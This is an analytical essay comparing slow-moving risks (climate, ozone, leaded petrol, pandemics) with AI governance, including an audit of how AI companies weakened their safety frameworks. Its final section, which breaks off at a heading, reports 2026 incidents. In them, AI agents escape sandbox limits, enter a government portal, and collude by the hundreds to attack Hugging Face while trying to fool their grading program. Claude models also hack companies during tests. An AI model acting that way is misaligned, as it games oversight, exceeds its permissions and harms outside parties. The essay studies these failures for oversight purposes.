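Policy helped make solar power cheap. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, found that policies that enlarged the market played a key role in the fall in solar panel prices between 1980 and 2012, mainly because manufacturers responded with more research and bigger factories. Governments paid for early panels that made little economic sense, and later buyers benefited even in countries with no climate policy. UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions directly. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of policy from those of cheaper technology, since policy lowered the price of the technology and the lower price made further policy easier to pass.

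The Paris ratchet probably deserves a smaller share of the credit, because the latest pledges barely changed the projections. It may have helped indirectly by making investors confident that demand for clean energy would last.

This record partly supports the hopeful view of slow risk. Decades of warning gave engineers time to develop substitutes, and those substitutes did more than most of the formal targets. The record also shows that a fixed baseline and yearly measurement are not enough to hold a target when meeting it is expensive and nearly 200 governments have to act. Because those obstacles were also present, we can't tell from the record how much of the failure was due to slowness.

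### What carries over to AI

Counting on future safeguards in AI is much like counting on carbon removal in climate policy. A developer might release a model with weak safeguards because it expects to have better ones before anyone does serious harm. That expectation may be reasonable, but the developer has not built the better safeguards yet. It could state the risk with and without them, just as a carbon budget can be stated with and without removal.

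Other lessons are harder to transfer, because climate policy has an agreed physical measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on global temperature wherever it comes from, so UNEP can add up every country's emissions and compare the sum with a target. AI risk has no common unit, so nobody can add one model's hacking ability to another's ability in virology and calculate how much of a global risk budget remains. Even with a common unit, governments have argued for thirty years about forests, baselines and credits. AI developers, who choose many of their own tests, have much more room to argue.

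Climate policy also works on a much longer time scale than AI development. The UK sets its caps 12 years ahead, and countries renew their Paris pledges every five years. An AI developer may release several models in a single year, so a review every five years would miss most of them. AI policymakers also can't count on having decades for a safer technology to become the cheaper one.

The climate responds slowly to what people do, which has made warming easier to predict and action easier to postpone. People who pay for emissions cuts today see little of the benefit, and those who delay rarely suffer the worst of the damage. If AI causes serious harm, that harm may come soon enough to affect the people responsible, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful. But most of the damage from further warming can still be prevented if the rise goes from 1.5 to 1.6°C, and no one knows whether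 crossing a limit in AI would leave as much time to recover.

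## Which slow risks have been brought under control, and why

We cannot use climate policy to determine whether institutions handle slow risks worse than sudden ones, because global warming is both slow and expensive to stop. Damage to the ozone layer and harm from leaded petrol also built up slowly, and governments eventually controlled both. Pandemics arrive suddenly and visibly, yet governments prepared badly for COVID-19 and have done little better since.

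### The selection problem

Researchers mostly study drift after disasters, which can make a harmless habit look dangerous. Suppose 900 of 1,000 chemical plants tolerate small departures from their safety rules, and this tolerance has no effect on whether a plant explodes. If ten plants explode, investigators should expect to find tolerated departures at nine of them. To learn that the habit was irrelevant, they would have to visit the intact plants, where it is just as common.

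The slow risks that become well known are a similarly biased sample. When officials deal with a slow danger early, nobody holds an inquiry and few people write books about it. The ozone treaty is an exception, but it is famous because it worked, so it can't show how often institutions succeed either. A few well-known cases can still test whether slowness itself causes failure. If it does, institutions should do worse on a slow danger than on a sudden one that is otherwise similar.

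### How a modest ozone treaty became a strict one

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1985, British scientists reported that the layer above their Antarctic station was losing about a third of its thickness each spring. They could detect the loss because the station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s.

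Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Its first cuts were modest.

| Meeting | Rule for CFCs in industrialized countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze, then cut by half by the end of the 1990s | Freeze on halons, used to put out fires |
| London, 1990 | Phase out by 2000 | More chemicals covered, and a fund for developing countries |
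| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase out by 1996 | Halons out by 1994, and limits on HCFCs, which had replaced some CFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | Already phased out | Cuts to HFCs, later replacements that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

The 1987 cuts would not have stopped the damage. Some CFCs last about a century in the atmosphere, so only about 1 percent of the accumulated gas breaks down each year. In the late 1980s, people were adding about 5 units of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, each year for every 100 units already in the atmosphere, so the total grew by about 4 units a year. Halving emissions to 2.5 units would still have let it grow by about 1.5.

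The habit of comparing each decision with the last had loosened standards at NASA, but it helped to tighten this one. Industry already expected to manage a 50 percent cut, so a ban in 2000 looked like a modest extension.

The treaty also made further action likely. Governments have to review the controls at least every four years, using the latest evidence. One panel assesses the science, and another covers the technology and its costs. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes the second panel briefing delegates on how much money developing countries would need. If governments cannot agree unanimously to speed up the cuts for a listed chemical, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the change binds every member without new ratification.

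Trade rules gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later could not sell to them, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from the new Multilateral Fund. Every country eventually ratified the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) calls this rare in its report *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

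Substitutes also mattered because they made stricter rules affordable, and the prospect of regulation helped to produce them. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and revived it when regulation seemed likely again. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of the company's revenue, and it could hope to sell the replacements.

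### Recovery, and the gaps that remain

By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Montreal Protocol. Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected* reports a NASA projection that the ozone layer would have been gone by 2060 without the treaty's bans. Since about 2000, the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

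The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. In November, American government scientists estimated that the Antarctic hole would recover in the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

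Comparing neighboring years would give a misleading picture of this recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. An unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica explains most of the difference. The 2026 hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its largest, and Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

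The treaty has also had a slow failure. It puts no limit on ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that governments allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak and that production would decline. Production has instead risen, and leakage is now typically 3.6 percent. At that rate, ozone recovery in the middle latitudes could be delayed by about seven years. MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years* adds that leakage of 0.5 percent would have delayed recovery by only one year compared with no leakage, so the exemption was reasonable on its original assumptions. It has come to permit much more harm than governments intended, although nobody loosened the text.

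Measurements of the air can reveal emissions that official reports miss. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Stations in South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Observed emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, still don't match what countries report. But in November 2026 the members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term ozone recovery is disappearing.

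At the same meeting, governments gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that this is 28 percent less than the record $965 million for the previous three years, and well below the minimum of $1.23 billion that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, considered necessary. The treaty is working for now. Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members met their first targets for HFCs and that world production peaked in 2023.

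### A century of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol was a slow risk that governments controlled very late. In 1921, Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Ethanol worked too, but the company could not profit from a patent on it. In 1924, lead poisoning killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and manufacturers suspended sales while the US Surgeon General investigated.

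At a conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison people so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. A government committee then examined about 250 workers over several months. It found no good reason for a ban, but cautioned that longer exposure might produce different results and called for further studies, which the government did not fund. For about forty years, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, an industry-funded scientist who argued that critics should have to prove harm before anyone restricted the product.

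Kehoe also had a contaminated baseline, because he and other researchers were comparing polluted people with other polluted people. He found lead in villagers in rural Mexico, far from heavy traffic, and concluded that the human body naturally contains a good deal of it. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that typical Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount.

The phase-out began partly because of smog rules. To meet them, American carmakers fitted catalytic converters from 1975, and lead ruins these converters, so new cars needed unleaded fuel. The average American's blood lead fell from 12.8 micrograms per deciliter in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990. American health officials now recommend follow-up for any child above 3.5. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning. UNEP estimates from modeling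 that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Even a fraction of that figure would mean that the delay caused a great many premature deaths.

This history is some of the best evidence for the strong claim. The substance and the companies were the same, but the sudden factory poisonings led to safer handling within a couple of years, while the slow poisoning by exhaust continued for half a century.

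### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

Pandemic risk, by contrast, was not brought under control, although experts had warned of a pandemic for years and everybody could see COVID-19 when it came. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index, a ranking by two American research centers and the Economist Intelligence Unit, gave countries an average of 40.2 out of 100 for readiness. The United States scored highest, at 83.5, but lost more than a million people to COVID-19. The index mainly measured capacities such as laboratories and plans, which did not reliably predict whether leaders would use them well.

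Spending had been falling too. The main US federal grants for state and local emergency health preparedness, which Congress expanded after the anthrax attacks of 2001, fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, a cut of about half after inflation. They rose to $735 million in 2023, but that was worth less than the 2020 amount after inflation. In 2021, a panel advising the G20 called for at least $15 billion a year in extra international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up in 2022, raised about $2 billion in total in its first two years. The readiness index averaged 38.9 when researchers repeated it in 2021. They had revised the scoring, so the small drop may not reflect a real change, but there was no sign of a large improvement.

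Parts of the emergency response were much better. Regulators authorized the first vaccines within a year, faster than for any earlier disease, because governments were suddenly willing to pay for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

A defender of the strong claim could reply that poor preparation is a slow failure, since budgets shrink and stockpiles age gradually between outbreaks. That is true, but counting neglect before a sudden event as mishandling a slow risk makes the claim hard to test, because almost any failure to prepare would then support it.

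### Comparing the conditions

The three cases differ in several ways that have little to do with speed.

| Condition | Ozone | Leaded petrol | Pandemics | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Good | Poor until the 1970s | Good once an outbreak spreads | Poor for diffuse harms, fair for some abilities |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, but they dominated the research | No, outbreaks can start almost anywhere | Yes for the most capable models |
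| Available substitutes | Yes, once companies developed them | Yes, from the start | Partial, since vaccines come after the outbreak begins | Few |
| Trigger for review | At least every four years | None for decades | Mainly emergencies | Mostly voluntary |
| Cost to incumbents | Low for the largest producer | High for makers of the additive | Mostly falls on taxpayers | High |

These ratings are judgments, and hindsight affects them. If the ozone treaty had failed, people might well have blamed the power of a few large chemical companies.

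Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any time, best meets the condition of having few producers. A small group of companies trains these models, mostly on chips from very few suppliers, so regulators know whom to approach. But a few producers can also dominate the evidence about a risk, as happened with leaded petrol, and AI developers run many of the tests on their own models. Having few producers helps even less when a developer releases a capable open-weight model.

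Measurement is harder for AI than for ozone. Developers can count how often a model completes a hacking task, but no instrument tracks loss of trust or of human influence the way the one at the Antarctic station tracked ozone. Substitutes are scarce because customers want the general ability that also creates the danger. A narrower model or a delayed release can work in some cases, but a company can't replace general ability with a safe equivalent as a refrigerator maker could replace one gas with another. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, but advanced models are the main business of several AI developers, so strict limits would cost them much more.

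Developers mostly choose the triggers for review in their own safety frameworks, and they can revise those triggers. Of the five conditions, this is probably the easiest for governments to improve, because setting a review date requires neither a scientific breakthrough nor a substitute.

### Does speed itself matter?

Comparisons within a case are more informative than comparisons between cases, because fewer other things differ. The ozone treaty has controlled some chemicals much better than others, although all of them do their damage slowly, so speed does not explain the difference. Airlines still use halon 1301 to put out fires because they lack effective alternatives, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Feedstocks escaped control because governments underestimated the leaks.

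Sudden risks vary in the same way. In 2003, health authorities contained SARS, a relative of COVID-19, within months, after about 8,000 known cases. People with SARS were most infectious when they were visibly ill, so doctors could find and isolate them. COVID-19 often spread before the infected person had symptoms, so the same methods could not stop it.

Even the contrast in the lead case may be due more to how visible the harm was than to how fast it happened. The factory workers fell violently ill at an identifiable workplace, whereas nobody could trace a particular child's lower test score to a particular driver's exhaust. The slowness of the harm contributed to that, because lead had time to spread until almost nobody was left unexposed for comparison.

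The comparison therefore doesn't support the strong claim. Slowness does harm mainly when it hides the damage or its cause, or when it shifts the damage onto people who come after the decision-makers. It can also help, by giving companies time to invent substitutes and governments time to tighten a weak first rule. Gradual AI progress would offer that time too, but in the case of lead, hardly anyone outside the industry measured the harm for forty years, and the extra time mostly made the problem larger.

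## How to check whether AI companies' safety standards have weakened

AI developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, so a new version may look thorough even if the company has just dropped promises it made a year earlier. Few readers go back to the old text, but an auditor can compare each promise with its earlier wording, the same method used for the shuttle's seals.

### What companies promise in a safety framework

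Most promises in a safety framework take effect only once a model crosses a specific threshold of dangerous capability, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). For example, a company might promise that if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it will protect the model against theft and misuse before releasing it. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), although most such measures remain voluntary.

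Many of the promises are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining an acceptable level of risk in terms outsiders could verify. Vague wording makes an audit harder because a company that promised to keep risk "acceptable" can accept more risk without revising its framework.

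### How to compare two versions

In *Silent Revision*, the most systematic comparison so far, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and nine related documents. Auditors need to save their own dated copies, because companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most only fixed typos or links, but by late March 2025 Meta had deleted a few words from its framework, so that it no longer covered models that match the most capable existing ones, only those that exceed them.

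The next step is to break each version into separate commitments and look for each one in the following version. Zhu counted any statement that commits a company to a practice, whether worded as "must" or only "may", and then labeled each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. Relocated commitments appear only in another document or in a list of non-binding recommendations.

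Only material changes count, such as replacing "will" with "may" or narrowing what a test covers. Rewording a sentence without changing its force does not count. If a company strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

Finally, the auditor compares each change with the company's own account of the revision, which may be a changelog, an announcement or a *redline*, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu classified a change as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction, partially announced if the account named only the general subject, and silent if the account did not identify the change at all. For instance, Microsoft partially announced a change to how often it discusses improvements to its framework. It used to do so every six months and now promises to do so at least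 every twelve. Its changelog lists "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers learn that the schedule changed but not that the discussions became less frequent.

These labels give two rates:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

### What happened to the promises

Zhu applied this method to 710 commitments in twelve revisions by the seven companies that had published at least two versions.

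| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced (strict rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, Oct. 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI 2, Apr. 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, Sept. 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| xAI, four revisions, Feb. 2025 to June 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |
| Microsoft, Feb. 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
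| Anthropic 3.0, Feb. 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta 2, Apr. 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, Apr. 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Naver 2.0, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

When companies materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it in 230 of just over 300 cases (75 percent). The share stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one company is left out, so no single company accounts for the result.

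The 75 percent figure describes how often companies weakened an old promise when they revised it. It leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added. Including them lowers the share of weakenings to about 48 percent of all material changes, which makes the revisions look roughly balanced.

Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because every commitment counts equally. A company could drop a promise to stop training a dangerous model and add three promises to publish reports, and the count would be three to one in favor of safety. An added commitment may also be optional, worded as something the company "may" do. An auditor should therefore pick out the few commitments that could stop a release and report on those separately.

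It also helps to track every old commitment, including those that didn't change. Of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions, companies had weakened, removed or relocated about 43 percent by the next version, strengthened 14 percent, and left 43 percent materially unchanged. A commitment was therefore about three times as likely to be weakened, removed or relocated as to be strengthened.

### What the companies told their readers

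Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Under the strict reading, 64 percent of those changes were not clearly identified in the company's account, while under the lenient reading the rate was 30 percent. Companies had partially announced the changes that make up the difference, about a third of the total, so a reader would know which part of the framework to check but not what to expect there.

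Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words but doesn't clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to do better, though eight revisions are too few to establish this. A redline is more dependable. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, while the company's changelog and version history clearly identified only three. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter and whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment.

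Under the strict reading, companies failed to clearly announce 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings, and this gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Companies were therefore about as likely to omit a weakening as a strengthening, but they described weakenings vaguely more often.

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organizations. Structural secrecy could explain why changelogs are incomplete, since the people who write them may not notice every change, but it does not explain why changes that weaken standards would be less visible than changes that strengthen them. That pattern fits better with the idea that organizations advertise the rules they add and say less about the ones they loosen. They need not intend to deceive anyone, since staff may just be more enthusiastic about the new measures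 they worked on.

### How far to trust these figures

The finding about the direction of the changes is more reliable than the finding about whether companies announced them. Zhu, the study's only author, designed the coding rules, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks. In one check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction, but much less on whether companies had announced them. Agreement about announcements was about 0.6 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement, below the 0.667 usually required even for tentative conclusions.

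The lenient rate also depends heavily on how a coder distinguishes a vague mention from no mention. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, and the share of weakenings from 77 to 75 percent.

Using Claude raises a further concern because its maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study. There is no obvious sign of favoritism, since the share of weakenings falls to 67 percent when Anthropic is left out.

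Some of the measured weakening also comes from the method. A commitment that already uses the strongest wording can't be worded more firmly, although a company can still widen its scope. Zhu's rule for mixed changes also adds 54 cases to the count of weakenings. Without them, the share of weakenings is 70 percent.

Nobody has applied the same method to standards in other industries, such as aviation or banking, so we can't tell whether AI companies weaken their commitments unusually often or describe their revisions unusually badly.

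Comparing texts also cannot show how a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could improve its internal safety work while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse.

### How Google DeepMind's threshold lost its baseline

Google DeepMind's framework includes a threshold for models that speed up AI research itself. In version 2.0, from February 2025, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, resulting in progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, released seven months later, requires that the model has "been used" this way and that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

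The best-known change is the removal of "2x", which gave outsiders a number to check. A defender could fairly reply that "e.g." made it only an example. The other two changes are harder to dismiss. One of them, the removal of "can", means that a model reaches the threshold only after it has accelerated research, rather than when it becomes able to, so the threshold no longer gives early warning.

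Replacing "2020–2024" with "historical" allows the baseline to shift. Suppose AI progress ran at a rate of 1 in 2020–2024, rose to 1.5 over the next two years and then reached 2.1. Both earlier rates are historical, but the latest rate is more than double the first and only 1.4 times the second, an increase someone could reasonably call less than substantial.

Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels. Zhu therefore counts the change as partially announced, but most readers would expect "sharpened" definitions to be worded more precisely.

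Stelling and colleagues found other losses of detail in the same revision. Version 2.0 named three councils that oversaw decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind used to promise to update a model's safety case, and now says only that it may. A new provision also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. But in version 3.1, the company strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened.

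Stelling and colleagues also compared two versions of the safety standards of xAI, which develops the Grok models. In a February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, but later said only that it "may notify" them. Some revision of a draft is to be expected, but xAI gave no reasons for these changes.

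Until June 2026, xAI required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK before release. It then replaced this limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. The old limit was extremely loose, but anyone who ran the test could check whether a model met it.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its promise to pause changed in two stages.

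| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards were not ready | What it could do if rivals were less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, Sept. 2023 | Pause training or delay the release of new models | Loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2, Oct. 2024 to May 2025 | Use interim measures, and in some cases pause training | Lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection |
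| 3.0, Feb. 2026 | Delay a highly capable model only while it has a significant lead | Follow its own plan, and treat stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry |

The 2026 change attracted far more attention than the earlier one, in which a general promise to pause became a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Anthropic explained the 2026 change at length, but Zhu found no mention of the earlier one in that explanation. By 2026 the promise had already become weaker and more conditional, so comparing version 3.0 only with version 2.2 understates the total change.

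Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had been slow to act on safety. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers.

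Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as binding. The reports assess the overall risk from its models every three to six months.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the policies in detail and reach a cautiously favorable view. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have required costly safeguards or a pause. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in its policy that it won't keep.

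However, Williams and Freund also show that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs too or if it has a clear lead. It used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic has also moved protection against model theft by state-level hackers from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Because Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, the new measures still depend largely on self-reporting.

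People also disagree about how firm the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that the policy could easily be taken as a binding promise. A LessWrong commenter on the post recalls Anthropic employees explicitly calling the policy a commitment and inviting people to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its word. An audit of the text can settle what the policy allowed, but not what employees led people to expect.

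The policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried about "frog-boiling" under the new approach. Once a company reaches a fixed trigger, it has to stop or visibly break its promise. If each Risk Report describes slightly more risk than the last, the company may never face that choice.

Two things partly protect against this. The reports are public, so outsiders can compare each one with the first and keep applying the thresholds from version 2.2. In October 2026, the outside organization METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report, on automated research and on misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings.

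Anthropic's threshold for automated research in version 3.0 was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This still specified both the amount of acceleration and the baseline, which Google DeepMind had stopped doing. But the same revision removed an earlier warning by dropping a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher.

### Telling learning from erosion

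Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether revisions follow safety information or competitive events, and what the revisions say. Revisions that reflect learning should refine or strengthen thresholds, while those that reflect normalization should make the wording more permissive and entrench provisions that depend on rivals' behavior.

| Revision | Change | Reason or evidence | Result of the test |
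|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Apr. 2025 | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | The new rule depends on rivals | Leans toward erosion |
| Google DeepMind, Sept. 2025 | Rivals' risk may influence deployment decisions | The new rule depends on rivals | Leans toward erosion |
| Microsoft, Feb. 2026 | Reviews its framework less often | Regulatory obligations | Fits neither explanation |
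| Anthropic, Feb. 2026 | Drops its unilateral promise to pause | Unclear tests, competition and slow governments | Mostly erosion |
| xAI, June 2026 | Drops its numerical limit on dishonesty | None given | Cannot decide |

Anthropic's revision provides the most evidence because the company explained its reasons. Some of them reflect what it had learned about how hard it is to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. That difficulty could justify rewriting the thresholds, but it doesn't show that the danger is smaller than Anthropic thought in 2023. If anything, the biology results suggest that the danger has grown.

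Anthropic also gave openly competitive reasons. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Dropping the pause counts as erosion because no new safety evidence justified it. It may still have been sensible if, as Anthropic argues, pausing alone would have handed the lead to less careful developers.

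Rules that refer to rivals can also raise a standard. In version 3.0, Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if those safeguards are more effective and cost about the same. But Stelling and colleagues warn that rules that let a company do less because a rival does less could weaken standards across the industry, as in the example of Alder and Birch. They acknowledge that a fixed limit could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

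The timing of a revision is weak evidence on its own because so much happens in AI. Suppose important competitive events and important safety findings each occur about once a month, at random and independently of each other. Any given revision would then have about a 63 percent chance of following at least one competitive event within 30 days, and the same chance of following a safety finding. About 40 percent of revisions would follow both, 23 percent only a competitive event, and 23 percent only a safety finding. Among twelve revisions, about three would seem to show erosion and about three would seem to show learning by chance alone.

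Some events also belong in both categories. If a rival releases a model with dangerous hacking skills, the release increases competitive pressure and provides evidence that withholding a similar model would now prevent less harm. The test can't show whether the pressure or the evidence led a company to change its rules.

A company's stated reasons for changing a standard may help, but outsiders can't always check them. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, written to meet its legal obligations. In June 2026 it revised the automated research threshold in that document, saying the new wording better reflected the danger. The change may reflect learning, but Zhu could not compare the new wording with the old because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them.

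A stronger version of the test would combine Zhu's record of which commitments weakened with a timeline of safety findings and competitive events. People who don't know the revision dates should compile the timeline, so that they can't choose events to match them. Zhu's collection ends in July 2026, so anyone continuing the work should begin by saving every version published since then, before companies replace or withdraw it.

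## How AI developers treat warning incidents

A company can leave a safety rule unchanged and still get used to breaking it, as NASA did with its rule against debris. Detecting this requires looking at the company's practice as well as comparing its written rules, and practice is easiest to judge after something has gone wrong.

### Five questions to ask after a near miss

1. Had anyone seen this kind of failure before?
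2. Did work stop, and for how long?
3. Did the company fix the cause, or only the damage?
4. Did it change how much risk it accepts, and in which direction?
5. Did the failure happen again?

NASA handled shuttle foam loss poorly when judged by these questions. It repaired the tiles, kept flying and came to accept that foam would keep breaking off.

Recurring failures and incident counts don't by themselves show how seriously a developer takes warnings. A failure can recur because nobody cared or because the problem is hard, and a company that searches for incidents will find more of them than one that doesn't.

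### The incidents of 2026

Most of the year's incidents involved *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Developers test them in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep them from reaching other computers.

| Date in 2026 | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | An unreleased OpenAI model gets around limits during internal use | OpenAI pauses access, then restores part of it |
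| June | An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government health portal | In September, Australia's prime minister complains of late notice |
| July 8–13 | OpenAI agents in a hacking test join forces and attack the company Hugging Face | OpenAI discloses this on July 21 and announces a training pause on August 18 |
| Disclosed in July | Anthropic's Claude models hack three companies during tests | Anthropic reports the breaches |
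| September 20 | An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | OpenAI pauses training until October 1 |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra often ignores instructions | OpenAI cancels its release |
| November 30 | None | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next large training run |

The best documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the program that graded them. About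 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the grading worked. Some joined even though they recognized that it was outside their assignment.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people at first thought that one or two agents were responsible. An auditor should revisit an incident after the investigation ends, because the company may have chosen its response when the problem looked small.

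### What OpenAI knew before July

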